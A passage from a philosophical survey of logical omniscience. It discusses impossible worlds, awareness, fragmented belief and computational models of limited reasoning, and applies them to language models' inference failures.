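3. If A→B is not in w, then A is in w and B is not. By step 1, w contains ¬(A→B), which gives both A and ¬B in one step. If A were missing, w would contain ¬A, which contradicts A. If B were present, it would contradict ¬B.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are the ordinary truth tables for ¬ and →, with "in w" in place of "true". So call each atomic sentence true if it is in w and false if it is not. Working up from shorter sentences to longer ones, every sentence in w then comes out true.

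All the sentences in w can therefore be true together, so w is consistent. An agent who can rule out every blatantly inconsistent maximal world is left with only possible worlds, which makes her logically omniscient.

With different rules, reaching the contradiction might take a few steps instead of one, but the number of steps would not grow with the difficulty of the problem. In *Problems in Epistemic Space*, Bjerring gives a second argument that makes this easier to see. Suppose a maximal world contains the premises of a thousand-line proof and the negation of its conclusion. The first line of the proof that is not in the world follows from earlier lines that are. By maximality, the world also contains the negation of that line, so one step gives a contradiction.

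Bjerring aimed this argument at Jago's *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, which proposed admitting only worlds that are not obviously impossible. Jago ordered impossible worlds by the fewest steps needed to derive an explicit contradiction from what is true there. A modeller could then describe a reasoner capable of n steps by discarding every world that yields a contradiction within n steps. But if the worlds are maximal, every impossible world yields a contradiction within one step, so a reasoner who can take one step is left with the same worlds as one who can take a million.

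### Worlds that leave sentences undecided

Bjerring thinks that giving up maximality is the most promising response. The set {A, B, A→(B→C), ¬C} can then be a world even though it contains neither B→C nor its negation, and an agent limited to one step of inference cannot rule it out.

It matters which sentences a world leaves undecided, though. Leaving out topics the agent has never thought about does not help, because the proof compares each sentence only with its own parts. Suppose a world decides only the sentences A, B, C, B→C and A→(B→C). There are 32 ways to accept or deny each of the five. Eight are consistent, and each of the other 24 is at most one step from a contradiction. A subtly inconsistent world must therefore contain some sentence and leave a part of that sentence undecided.

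Bjerring describes a world with an odd kind of gap. It contains "it is raining and it is cold" and nothing else, not even "it is raining". No contradiction follows from it, so an agent can't rule it out by finding one. An agent who considers this world possible need not believe that it is raining, or even that if it is raining, it is raining. Ignorance of a topic can explain some gaps, but not this one, because anyone who understands the conjunction understands "it is raining".

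A modeller might therefore let the agent also rule out any world that omits a sentence that follows in one step from sentences it contains. Bjerring shows that this makes the agent omniscient again. If a world is not closed under logic, some proof from its sentences reaches a line it does not contain, and the first such line follows in one step from sentences it does contain. The agent would rule out every such world, so only worlds closed under logic would remain.

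If the modeller keeps the gaps, he can stop an agent from treating the denial of an easy consequence as possible, but he can't ensure that she believes the consequence, which he also wanted. If she believes A and A→B, no world she considers possible contains ¬B, since that would be a blatant inconsistency. But some of those worlds may contain neither B nor ¬B, so she need not believe B.

Bjerring concludes, more radically, that a model of ordinary reasoners cannot treat learning by reasoning as eliminating worlds. If so, impossible worlds would lose their best defence against the charge that they are only lists. Bjerring's conclusion follows if one fixed set of worlds has to guarantee all the easy inferences at once, but it is less clear that it follows if the worlds an agent considers possible can change with each step of her reasoning, as in the model Bjerring later built with Skipper.

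### Jago's proposal that no particular oversight is definite

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, argues that the puzzle would arise even if nobody used worlds to model knowledge. A rational person seems to know the trivial consequences of what she knows. Every consequence, however remote, can be reached through a chain of trivial steps. Since she does not know all these consequences, she must fail to know some trivial consequence of what she knows, which Jago calls an epistemic oversight. But it seems wrong to say of any particular trivial step that a rational person has missed it.

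Jago compares this to vagueness. A party guest who takes three sweets from a box is not greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can say at which number greed begins. Similarly, Jago thinks a rational person does have oversights, but it is never determinate that a particular trivial inference is one of them. If so, nobody is ever in a position to assert that she has missed that inference.

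Some support comes from how people ordinarily ascribe beliefs. Jago points out that someone making plans for next week believes that the world will not end before then, though she has not considered the question. A good but fallible test is whether she would say yes if asked, provided she was sincere and attentive. Suppose a friend asks the woman on her way to the museum, "If today is Monday, is the museum closed?" She would probably say yes, so it is hard to insist that she did not already believe it.

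Jago's formal model uses partial worlds. Each world has one list of sentences that are true there and another of sentences that are false there, and a sentence may be on neither. He also orders the worlds in a new way, ranking each by the size of the smallest proof that it is inconsistent. The proofs work by breaking sentences into their parts. A world with a better hidden contradiction has a higher rank, and if no proof shows that a world is inconsistent, its rank is infinite.

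The modeller chooses a cutoff and admits only worlds of higher rank. A sentence is then a trivial consequence of some premises if no admitted world makes the premises true and the sentence false. Jago gives the lowest cutoff at which various inferences become trivial, including these:

| Inference | Lowest cutoff |
|---|---|
| From A∧B to A | 2 |
| From A→B and A to B | 3 |
| From A∨B and ¬A to B | 4 |
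| From A→B and ¬B to ¬A | 5 |
| From ¬(A∧B) to ¬A∨¬B | 7 |

By the same count, the inference from A, B and A→(B→C) to C is trivial only if the cutoff is at least 5. At a cutoff of 3, each of the two steps to C is trivial, but C is not a trivial consequence of the three premises.

Jago represents indeterminacy by giving each agent alternative sets of worlds in addition to her actual set. For each sentence φ that is not false at any of her worlds, one alternative leaves out the impossible worlds where φ is neither true nor false. A claim about the agent is determinately true if it is true on her actual set and on every alternative.

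Suppose the cutoff is 3 and some of the worlds the woman considers possible are silent about B→C. On her actual set of worlds, she does not believe B→C. But she believes A and A→(B→C), so none of her worlds can make B→C false. One alternative to that set therefore leaves out the silent worlds, and on that alternative she does believe B→C. So it is indeterminate whether she believes B→C. Jago proves in general that if an agent determinately knows some premises, it is never determinate that she fails to know a trivial consequence of them. The theorem does not cover C at this cutoff, so she can determinately fail to believe that the museum is closed.

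This explains why it feels wrong to accuse a rational person of a particular oversight, but it is weaker than what Bjerring asked for. He wanted an agent who knows the easy consequences, while Jago guarantees only that the agent never determinately fails to know them. The alternatives also look ad hoc. Jago says he does not want to write the principle into the model by hand, yet for each sentence in question he includes an alternative that drops worlds just because they are silent about it.

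A more serious problem is that some oversights seem definite. If the woman's friend asks her the question and she sincerely says no, she has missed that inference. Jago can answer that his theory concerns what rationality requires, not what people find obvious, and that she was not being rational at that moment. That is a fair reply, but it means the theory does not describe people when they miss an inference.

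Berto and Jago later used similar proof rules to explain why some deductions are informative and others are not. In *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, Panahy (2023) finds the approach promising but argues that their definitions do not capture what they intended.

### Letting blatant contradictions in

A modeller could also keep maximal worlds and accept that agents consider some blatantly inconsistent ones possible. Jago counts sets containing A∧¬A as worlds, to help give contradictory sentences a content, but he holds that no rational agent could consider such a world possible. His view does not avoid the theorem, which also applies if the modeller restricts only the worlds that an agent may consider possible.

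There is a case for going further, because a contradiction can be one step away and still be hard to find. Suppose 2,491 is prime in some maximal world, and count each line of a written multiplication as one step. The world might contain 47 × 50 = 2,350, 47 × 3 = 141 and 2,350 + 141 = 2,491, but also 47 × 53 ≠ 2,491. Anybody who saw these sentences side by side would reject the world. But a maximal world contains infinitely many sentences, and a person would know to compare these only if they already suspected that 47 is a factor. Bjerring's definition counts the steps from these sentences to the contradiction but ignores the work of finding them.

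So a world can be "blatantly" inconsistent in Bjerring's sense without being obviously inconsistent, and a sensible reasoner may well fail to rule it out. This seems the best reason to doubt his third condition, but it does not help much with the museum case, where the reasoner has only a handful of sentences to compare.

However, the model no longer guarantees any easy inference. As with Rantala's lists, a modeller can represent the woman as having reached any stage in her reasoning towards C by choosing which worlds to include, but only if he already knows which inferences she has made. Bjerring fairly objects that knowing some suitable set of worlds exists is not useful without a method for picking it out.

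### A machine that usually makes the easy inferences

Real reasoners sometimes miss even one-step inferences. In Bjerring's example, he knows that it has started to rain and that if it rains he will get wet, but a passing car distracts him and he fails to conclude that he will get wet, even though he is capable of making the inference. His formal agents, by contrast, always draw the obvious consequences.

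Suppose a language model gets 98 out of every 100 one-step inferences right. If a modeller excludes all blatantly inconsistent maximal worlds, he wrongly describes the language model as logically omniscient. If he admits every list of sentences and says no more, he leaves out that it is usually right. There is also no fixed number of steps beyond which it always fails. If its mistakes were independent, it would get through ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, and through fifty steps about 36%.

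A set W′ of worlds describes what an agent believes on one occasion, so a modeller can represent a success rate over many occasions by letting W′ vary between them. When the language model misses B→C, W′ includes a world that is silent about B→C or denies it. On most other occasions, W′ includes no such world. The demand that a reasoner never consider a blatantly inconsistent world possible then becomes a testable claim about how often the reasoner does so.

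Jago's indeterminacy fits a language model less well than it fits a rational person. A researcher can give the model the same input again with the same settings and check whether it misses the same step. If it sincerely denied B→C every time, in whatever sense a machine can be sincere, there would be little reason to call the failure indeterminate. Jago's test of asking also needs care, because the question "If today is Monday, is the museum closed today?" may prompt an inference the model had not made before. A "yes" shows that the model can take the step, but not that it had already done so when it recommended a visit to the museum.

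## Awareness and fragmented belief

A chess player may make a bad move because he does not see that it allows an easy checkmate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds help to describe this mistake. The player would have to treat as possible a situation in which his move was safe, and Schwarz finds no plausible account of what that situation would be like, whether the opponent can't move a bishop in it or the bishop's attack is no threat. He thinks the player had the relevant information but failed to access it.

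In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) set out two older repairs that suit that diagnosis, because both keep every world consistent and change the rule for belief. The first counts a belief as explicit only if the agent is aware of it, and the second divides her beliefs into separate bodies. The full version of the paper (1988) stresses that the omniscience problem has several sources, so one repair may work where the other fails.

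### Awareness as a filter

An awareness model adds an awareness set to the standard model. This is the set of sentences that the agent can entertain, or has in view, in a given situation. The new rule is:

B φ is true exactly when φ is true in every world in W′ and φ is in the awareness set.

B now stands for explicit belief. The first half of the rule, which used to define belief, now defines implicit belief. Implicit belief is still closed under logical consequence, and the explicit beliefs are the implicit beliefs that are also in the awareness set.

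The effect depends on which sentences the set may contain. In one version, the modeller lists the atomic sentences that the agent understands, and the agent is aware of every sentence built from them. Awareness then means having the concepts. In the other version, the set may contain any sentences at all.

The vocabulary version handles the case of William III well. He had no concept of nuclear war, so the longer equivalent of "England could avoid a war with France" is not in his awareness set. He can therefore explicitly believe the shorter sentence without explicitly believing the longer one.

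Requiring awareness of a sentence's concepts limits explicit belief only for people who lack those concepts. Suppose a child has never heard of composite numbers, and a mathematician sees the number 2,491 for the first time. "2,491 is composite" is true in every possible world, so both believe it implicitly. The child doesn't believe it explicitly, because she lacks the concept "composite". But the mathematician understands the sentence, so she counts as believing it explicitly before she has tried any division.

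The museum case goes wrong too. The woman believes A→(B→C), where C is "the museum is closed today". Anyone with the vocabulary for the conditional has the vocabulary for C. She therefore explicitly believes that the museum is closed, so her walk there again makes no sense.

If the awareness set can be arbitrary, the modeller can leave out "2,491 is composite" until the mathematician finds the factors, and leave out C until the woman draws her conclusion. This gives the right answers but stretches the word "aware", because the mathematician is considering whether 2,491 is composite and so is aware of the question in any ordinary sense. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, distinguish awareness *of* something, which concerns the atomic sentences an agent can entertain, from awareness *that* something is so, which can include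 what she is able to compute in a limited time. The arbitrary set has to represent the second kind, so the modeller must already know what the agent has worked out, as with a free choice of impossible worlds.

An awareness set can also only remove beliefs. "2,491 is prime" is false in every possible world, so nobody who considers even one world possible can believe it, whatever is in her awareness set. For the same reason, her explicit beliefs can't contradict one another, and her credences (degrees of belief) stay coherent. A modeller can avoid this by leaving W′ empty, so that she implicitly believes everything and the awareness set alone determines what she believes explicitly. Halpern and Pucella use this construction in showing that an awareness model can reproduce any finite set of beliefs, including contradictory ones, but a model built this way is only a list of sentences.

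### Knowing an answer because somebody asked

Kubono and Tojo argue that the vocabulary version fails even when the trouble is that something has not occurred to the agent. Their example is a geometry exam that asks "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The last step of the solution uses three facts:

- Two sides of a certain triangle are equal.
- The angles opposite those sides add up to 60 degrees.
- Angles opposite equal sides are equal.

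Each of the two angles is therefore 30 degrees, and x is one of them. To get the second fact, a student needs the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. One student has this theorem in mind, but another does not, so she never considers the sum of the two angles and gets stuck.

Both students know implicitly whatever follows from the diagram and the geometry they have learned, including that x is 30 degrees. The exam question makes both aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees". By the rule above, the stuck student now knows the answer explicitly, just because somebody asked her. Kubono and Tojo object that a person who knows something by inference must be aware of everything the inference uses. They write about knowledge, but the objection applies to belief as well.

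Their remedy is to enlarge the set of worlds that count for explicit belief. Two worlds look the same to an agent if she is aware of the same atomic sentences in both and the worlds agree on all of these. The modeller starts with the actual world and adds every world that looks the same to the agent, then every world that her information would not exclude if she were in one of those. The modeller repeats these two steps on the new worlds until there are no more to add. The agent explicitly believes φ if φ is in her awareness set and is true in all the worlds collected.

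Three worlds are enough for the exam. In each of them, the two sides are equal and so are angles opposite equal sides.

| World | The two angles add up to 60° | x is 30° |
|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | true | true |
| v | false | true |
| u | false | false |

In w, the students' information excludes v and u, but in v it would not exclude u. The stuck student is unaware of the sum of the angles, so w and v look the same to her. The modeller therefore adds v, and then u. Because x is not 30 degrees in u, she does not explicitly know the answer. The other student is aware of the sum, so v looks different from w to her. The modeller stops at w in her case, and that student knows the answer.

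The revised rule separates information that a reminder would bring to mind from information that takes more than a reminder. Someone reading a cookbook may not be thinking about the colour of her phone, but she can recall it if asked. The stuck student has heard the sentence she needs to judge and still cannot judge it.

However, no triangle could be as v describes. If angles opposite equal sides are equal and one of them is 30 degrees, the two must add up to 60. Kubono and Tojo can include v because they deliberately assume no theory of geometry, so their worlds have to obey only the logic of "not", "and" and "if". If the worlds also had to obey geometry, v would be excluded and the stuck student would again count as knowing the answer. The remedy's own main example therefore relies on a world that is impossible in a wider sense.

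The revision does not help with the museum either. An agent still explicitly believes every logical truth she has the vocabulary for, and every consequence in that vocabulary of her explicit beliefs, taken singly or together. Kubono and Tojo say they are not trying to model a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

### What a language model could be aware of

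If awareness means having the concepts, training gives a language model a fixed and enormous awareness set. The set would exclude words coined after training and private code names, but few of a language model's mistakes come from lacking such concepts.

Another candidate is the prompt plus whatever the language model has written so far. Kubono and Tojo suggest something similar for computer systems generally. A system's implicit knowledge is everything that follows from its stored information, and its awareness is the information currently in focus. Its explicit knowledge is only what it can infer from the information in focus. Text has the advantage that anybody can read it, but language models also use facts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so a set limited to the text would leave out much of what goes into an answer. A closer match might be the information that a forward pass has made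 available to the network's later layers, although researchers would first have to find that information, perhaps with a probe.

The exam problem still arises on any of these readings. Asking a language model "Is 2,491 composite?" makes it aware of the sentence "2,491 is composite". Under the original rule, the model then explicitly believes that sentence, so answering "no" would contradict a belief that the question created.

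### Several bodies of belief

Fagin and Halpern describe the agent in their other repair as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. A fragment is one of these separate bodies of belief. In the formal model it is a non-empty set of possible worlds, and the agent has several such sets in place of the single set W′. The rule is:

B φ is true exactly when φ is true in every world of at least one fragment.

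Suppose one fragment contains what the woman knows about the museum and another contains what she knows about the date. Each fragment keeps only some of the eight worlds in the museum example.

| Fragment | What it contains | Worlds left | Is C true in all of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | A and A→(B→C) | 3 | no |
| Date | B | 4 | no |
| The two combined | all three premises | 1 | yes |

She believes all three premises but not C. If she combines the fragments, only the world in both remains, and she realizes that the museum is closed. This model seems a natural account of what happens when people forget what day it is. She already believes B→C, because A and A→(B→C) are in the same fragment. A modeller who thinks she hasn't inferred B→C would need a third fragment.

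An agent can also hold contradictory beliefs if one fragment supports φ and another supports ¬φ. No fragment supports φ∧¬φ, so she does not believe an outright contradiction, and her other beliefs are unaffected. In 1982, Lewis gave an example from his own life, which *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) retells. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis thought that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations.

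Dividing an agent's beliefs into fragments blocks only inferences that combine beliefs from different fragments. Her beliefs are no longer closed under believed implication or conjunction. But each fragment consists of possible worlds, so she is still logically omniscient within it and believes every consequence of any single belief. She also believes every necessary truth, such as that 2,491 is composite, however finely her beliefs are divided, because a necessary truth holds in every world of every fragment.

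### Stalnaker's beliefs about sentences

Stalnaker held a view like the one Soysal defends. He thought that someone who is unsure whether 2,491 is composite really lacks information about what the sentence "2,491 is composite" expresses. This person has not ruled out possible worlds where the sentence expresses a falsehood.

Stalnaker saw that this view, taken alone, fails because of closure. Anyone who knew that the axioms of a system of logic express truths, and that its rules lead only from truths to truths, would know that every theorem expresses a truth. Stalnaker therefore added fragments, so that information about the axioms and rules can be scattered across them. Before she multiplies 47 by 53 to get 2,491, a person might have "47 × 50 = 2,350" in one fragment and "47 × 3 = 141" in another.

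Bjerring and Tang accept both parts of this strategy for the sake of argument, but object that the agent is still omniscient about sentences within each fragment. If a fragment contains the information that certain premises are true, along with the rules needed to derive a conclusion, then that conclusion is true in every world of the fragment, however long the proof. Two premises and the rules for two connectives are enough to produce theorems far too complex for ordinary people to know.

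A defender could reply that premises and rules hardly ever occur in the same fragment, but then nothing guarantees even the easy inferences. In an example from Bjerring and Tang, a person might believe that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without concluding that it has many fountains. Another reply is that she knows the rule in general but fails to see that it applies to these sentences. Bjerring and Tang answer that she understands both sentences, so it is hard to see what could explain her failure.

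A more promising reply is that knowing how to use a rule is a habit rather than a piece of information. Someone who has the habit usually moves from beliefs in one or two fragments to a new belief in another. Bjerring and Tang consider a version of this reply and say it needs an account of how fragments interact. They add that a logic student can surely also know the rule as a piece of information. Both points are fair. The reply also means that the limits on what a person believes come mainly from how she combines her fragments, which the fragments themselves do not explain.

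### Access tables

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo specify when each piece of information is available. In an example from Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, whom he seldom sees. If somebody asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If somebody asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't remember. An access table records this:

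| What somebody asks Jack for | Information available to him |
|---|---|
| The apartment, given the name | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| The name, given the apartment | nothing relevant |

Such tables record more than a set of fragments does. Suppose one witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse, picking out fat, beardless men but helping the artist to draw a thin man with a beard. Both witnesses believe that the criminal had a beard and also that he had none, so the rule for fragments does not distinguish between them. Their access tables differ, however, and can be used to predict what each witness will do next.

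*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) represents an agent's beliefs with a table in which each row assigns probabilities to possible worlds. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that she believes whatever at least one row supports. A person who has known how to spell "dreamt" for years may still be stuck when asked whether any English word ends in "mt". The row for being stuck gives a low probability to the correct spelling, and therefore a high probability to the claim that the word is not spelled that way. Under the rejected rule, she would be confident both that "dreamt" ends in "mt" and that it does not. Requiring every row to support a belief would be no better, because it would imply that she does not know how to spell the word. Elga and Rayo propose ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people expect from somebody who has it.

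This is vague, but it lets Elga and Rayo describe a mistake about 2,491. No row can contain a world where 2,491 is prime, but if the table predicts that a person will say "prime" and rely on sentences that follow from that, she may still count as believing that it is. Their own example is the logician Gottlob Frege, whose system turned out to be inconsistent. His mistake was about mathematics, not words, but they point out that the behaviour that goes with mathematical beliefs is mostly linguistic.

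The rows also give them a way to model reasoning. They include possible worlds where words such as "and" do not work in the usual way, much as Cresswell did. In each row, these words have to behave normally only in connection with sentences that the agent is attending to. Suppose that Watson can pay £5 for a bet that will win him £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

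((S∧¬W)∨S) ∧ (¬(W∧S) ∧ ((S∧W)∨W))

The first part amounts to "it is sunny", and the rest to "it is not both windy and sunny, and it is windy". Together they are a contradiction, but Watson at first attends only to the whole sentence, so he may think it could be true. When he attends to S and ¬W, he rules out the worlds where "S∧¬W" has an unusual truth value. He then does the same for larger parts until the whole sentence is false in every remaining world, and he declines the bet.

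Bjerring and Tang object that the chain of easy steps should not stop. If S and W are in view along with the rule for "and", then S∧W follows obviously, then W∧(S∧W), and so on. Elga and Rayo would have to say that the longer sentence is not in view although all its parts are. That is less strange than Bjerring and Tang suggest, since a person can hardly attend to a sentence she has not yet put together. The objection is harder to answer if Watson knows the general rule for "and" as a piece of information, because the rule then holds for all sentences in every world in the row.

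### Beliefs as answers to questions

Elga and Rayo let the modeller decide how finely to divide situations. If each exact question had its own row, the table would only list behaviour. In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) objects that such tables make it too hard to predict when somebody will act on a belief. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy, nobody expects her to do so only when some separate condition activates the belief.

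Hoek ties each belief to a question instead. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. A choice raises a question when any complete answer would settle how each of the agent's options would turn out. The agent acts on a belief whenever she faces a choice that raises its question. "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" and "Which English words end in 'mt'?" divide the worlds differently, so a person can have an answer to one and not to the other.

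One question is part of a larger one if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?" If an agent has a belief about the larger question, Hoek requires her to believe whatever that belief implies about the smaller one. She must also combine any belief about the smaller question with her belief about the larger one.

These requirements leave room for mistakes when neither question is part of the other. Hoek mentions an experiment in which students at the University of Arizona estimated the number of murders in a year. One group was asked about Detroit and another about Michigan, and the median estimate was 200 for Detroit but only 100 for the whole state. One person could easily hold both beliefs, and she would correct them if she thought about Detroit and Michigan together. For Hoek, deduction often means taking up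 a combined question like this. A later chapter, *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2023), requires rational believers to avoid only blatant inconsistencies.

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal show in *Idle Questions* that omniscience returns if believing an answer to a question requires believing the answers to its parts. Suppose that the security code on Chip's bank card is 107 and that he knows it by heart. Any complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so Chip must believe that it is prime, and likewise that it is the 28th prime. Someone whose code was 2,491 would have to believe that her code was composite. The problem is worse for the sentence "2,491 is composite", which is true in every world. The question whether it is true does not divide the worlds, so on Hoek's definition it is part of every question. Anyone who believes anything must therefore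 believe that 2,491 is composite.

They also use one of Hoek's examples against him. Juliet sees the digits 6300 at the end of a smudged phone number and recognizes it as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she dials the first six digits of his number but can't remember the last four. Hoek says she faces a different question in the booth. Kipper and colleagues reply that the question there is "What is Romeo's number?", and that she has a partial answer, since she dialled six digits. Whether his number ends in 6300 is part of that question, so by Hoek's rule she should combine the two beliefs and finish dialling.

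### Does a prompt select a fragment?

Access tables are easy to apply to language models because they don't describe what goes on inside an agent. A researcher can sort prompts into kinds, such as those that give a name and ask for an apartment, and record what information the model uses for each. Each prompt then selects a row of the table by definition. It may also select a fragment in a stronger sense, a body of information that the network keeps apart from the rest, but that depends on the network's internal workings. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access, based on how an agent processes its representations. The processing explanation may suit a language model better, since the same trained weights are available whatever the prompt, and the prompt affects what the network does with them.

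A language model's answers sometimes differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to belief. A model that recommends bleeding a patient when asked to play a medieval physician need not have a fragment of belief in which bleeding is a good treatment.

Hoek's theory makes the more definite prediction that two prompts raising the same question should get the same answer, however they are worded. If wording alone changes the answer, Elga and Rayo can add a row to their table, though a table with a row for every wording would explain very little. Stalnaker's appeal to beliefs about sentences fits language models rather well, because the models learn from text, and much of what they learn is about which sentences people accept.

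The museum example can be used to test the fragmentation account. Suppose a language model recommends a visit when the date appears only at the top of a long document, but not when the user mentions that today is Monday. We can then reasonably say that the model had the date but did not combine it with what it knew about the museum. If the model still recommends a visit when a single short prompt contains all three premises, fragmentation explains much less. A defender would have to say that the model kept the premises apart even then, which is the extreme fragmentation that Bjerring and Tang criticize.

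Dividing a language model's information into fragments cannot explain why it calls 2,491 prime, since the number is composite in every fragment. Stalnaker could say that the model has not combined what it knows about the sentences involved, but combining that knowledge amounts to doing the multiplication. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal think that the flaws in question-relative belief lead naturally to a more promising account. Judging by their title, that account might also consider the agent's circumstances and the algorithms it uses.

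## Belief limited by computation

Someone who is halfway through dividing 2,491 by the primes has not yet worked out the answer, so no fragment of her beliefs contains it. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have modelled this kind of unfinished reasoning directly. Their agents have a stock of information and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and the modeller specifies how far the procedure can go.

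### A stock of sentences and a set of rules

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, represented a robot or other agent by an initial set of sentences in an internal language and a set of inference rules. The agent believes the initial sentences and everything it can derive from them by using its rules any number of times. The rules may be incomplete, so the agent may not be able to derive every consequence of the initial sentences.

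If the modeller leaves out a rule, the agent misses every conclusion that depends on it. This suits the student who cannot solve x + a = b because he lacks a rule, but it suits the woman on her way to the museum less well. She believes A ("the museum closes on Mondays"), B ("today is Monday") and A→(B→C), but has not concluded C ("the museum is closed today"). If her rules include modus ponens, she believes C. If they include neither modus ponens nor another rule that yields the same conclusions, she cannot even conclude B→C, although she surely understands the word "if".

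Kaplan and Schubert (2000) also leave the agent's reasoning mechanism open, requiring only that it be a finite computational process that meets certain constraints. They show that one agent can then reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating the other's process.

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Duc objects to any model that describes an agent by a fixed, weak set of rules, because real agents do not always reason in the same way. However weak the rules are, an observer cannot safely infer that the agent has applied them, so the model may still credit her with inferences she has not made. Rules weak enough to avoid omniscience may also leave out most of the reasoning that a competent agent can do.

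### An algorithm that can answer "?"

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, let an algorithm determine what the agent knows. A knowledge algorithm takes a sentence and answers "Yes", "No" or "?". In the version that Halpern and Pucella use, the rule for belief is:

B φ is true exactly when the algorithm answers "Yes" to φ.

The original version also gives the algorithm a description of the agent's current information, so its answers can change as the agent learns. The model still has worlds, but they now serve only as a standard for checking the algorithm and no longer determine what the agent believes. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only to sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only to sentences that are false in at least one of those worlds. A sound algorithm may answer "?" to any sentence.

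Here is a knowledge algorithm for the sentence "n is composite", with a reasoning budget of d divisions:

1. Divide n by the primes up to its square root, in order, making at most d divisions.
2. If a division leaves no remainder, answer "Yes".
3. If every prime up to the square root leaves a remainder, answer "No".
4. If the budget runs out first, answer "?".

The square root of 2,491 is just under 50, so there are fifteen primes to try, and only the last, 47, divides 2,491. The table compares 2,491 with 2,479, which is 37 × 67, and with 2,477, which is prime.

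| Budget | 2,477 | 2,479 | 2,491 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 divisions | ? | ? | ? |
| 12 divisions | ? | Yes | ? |
| 14 divisions | ? | Yes | ? |
| 15 divisions | No | Yes | Yes |

With 14 divisions, the agent has no opinion about whether 2,491 is prime, and with 15 it believes that the number is composite. A modeller can represent a mistaken belief with an unsound algorithm. If the algorithm tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7, and answers "Yes" to "n is prime" when none of them divides n, the agent believes that 2,491 is prime. Many people probably do something like this when they say that a number looks prime.

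However, under this rule, an agent counts as believing a statement if the algorithm would answer "Yes", whether or not anyone has run it. An agent with a budget of 15 counts as believing that 2,491 is composite before it has divided by 2. If explicit belief means what the agent can use now, the budget must be small enough that the wait does not matter, and how small depends on the task.

Whether an agent can factor a number depends on its algorithm as well as its budget. Fermat's method looks for a square that exceeds the number being factored by another square. For 2,491 it succeeds on the first try, because 50² exceeds 2,491 by 9, or 3². For 2,479 it needs three tries, because 50² and 51² exceed 2,479 by 21 and 122, which are not squares, while 52² exceeds it by 225, or 15². An agent that uses Fermat's method therefore finds 2,491 easier to factor than 2,479, the reverse of the order for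 trial division.

### Levels of belief

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), Levesque explained that he also wanted his logic of belief to be practical for computers. Gerhard Lakemeyer, Levesque and others later developed a system of belief levels, in which a modeller can allow more or less reasoning by changing one number. In *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) studied a version without quantifiers.

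The agent's information is a set of clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", such as "Sally's father is Frank or Sally's father is Fred". The levels work like this:

- At level 0, the agent believes the clauses she has written down, and whatever she gets by crossing out alternatives that her information rules out. She may also weaken a clause by adding alternatives.
- At level k + 1, she may choose one question and go through all its possible answers. She believes φ if each answer, when she adds it to her information, lets her believe φ at level k.

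In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent knows that Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and that whichever of them is her father is rich. At level 0, the agent does not believe that Frank or Fred is rich. At level 1, it can consider each possible answer to who Sally's father is. If he is Frank, then Frank is rich, and if he is Fred, then Fred is rich. Any other answer contradicts what the agent knows, so it believes that Frank or Fred is rich.

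In the museum example, by contrast, the woman believes at level 0 that the museum is closed. The conditional A→(B→C) can be written as the clause "not A, or not B, or C". She believes A and B, so she crosses out the first two alternatives and is left with C. She would also believe the conclusion of a chain of a thousand conditionals at level 0, because belief levels measure how many times a reasoner has to split a problem into cases, and crossing out alternatives requires no splitting.

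### How hard it is to find the consequences

Chen and colleagues study how long it takes a computer to decide whether an agent with given information believes a given sentence at level k. For any fixed k, the time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. But that power rises with k. The known bound is proportional to 2ᵏnᵏ⁺³, so when n is 100, each extra level multiplies the bound by 200.

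If k is part of the problem and the information can mention any number of unknowns, such as Sally's father, the task becomes PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Ordinary, unlimited reasoning with the same sentences is in the class co-NP, where every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is a possible world where the information is true and the conclusion is false.

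Deciding what a limited reasoner believes is at least as hard as deciding what follows from her information, and it is harder unless the two complexity classes turn out to be the same. This is because she has to choose her case splits well. Chen and colleagues give an example where two splits are enough if she starts with the right question and lets the answer determine the next one, but not if she starts with another question.

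A computer can test whether a conclusion follows in propositional logic by checking whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. No one knows whether any method can always do this in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question.

Even a method that avoided exponential time might be too slow for a real agent. A running time of 2 to the power √n is less than exponential, but it is still 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 10,000. First-order logic poses a different obstacle, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether any given formula is valid.

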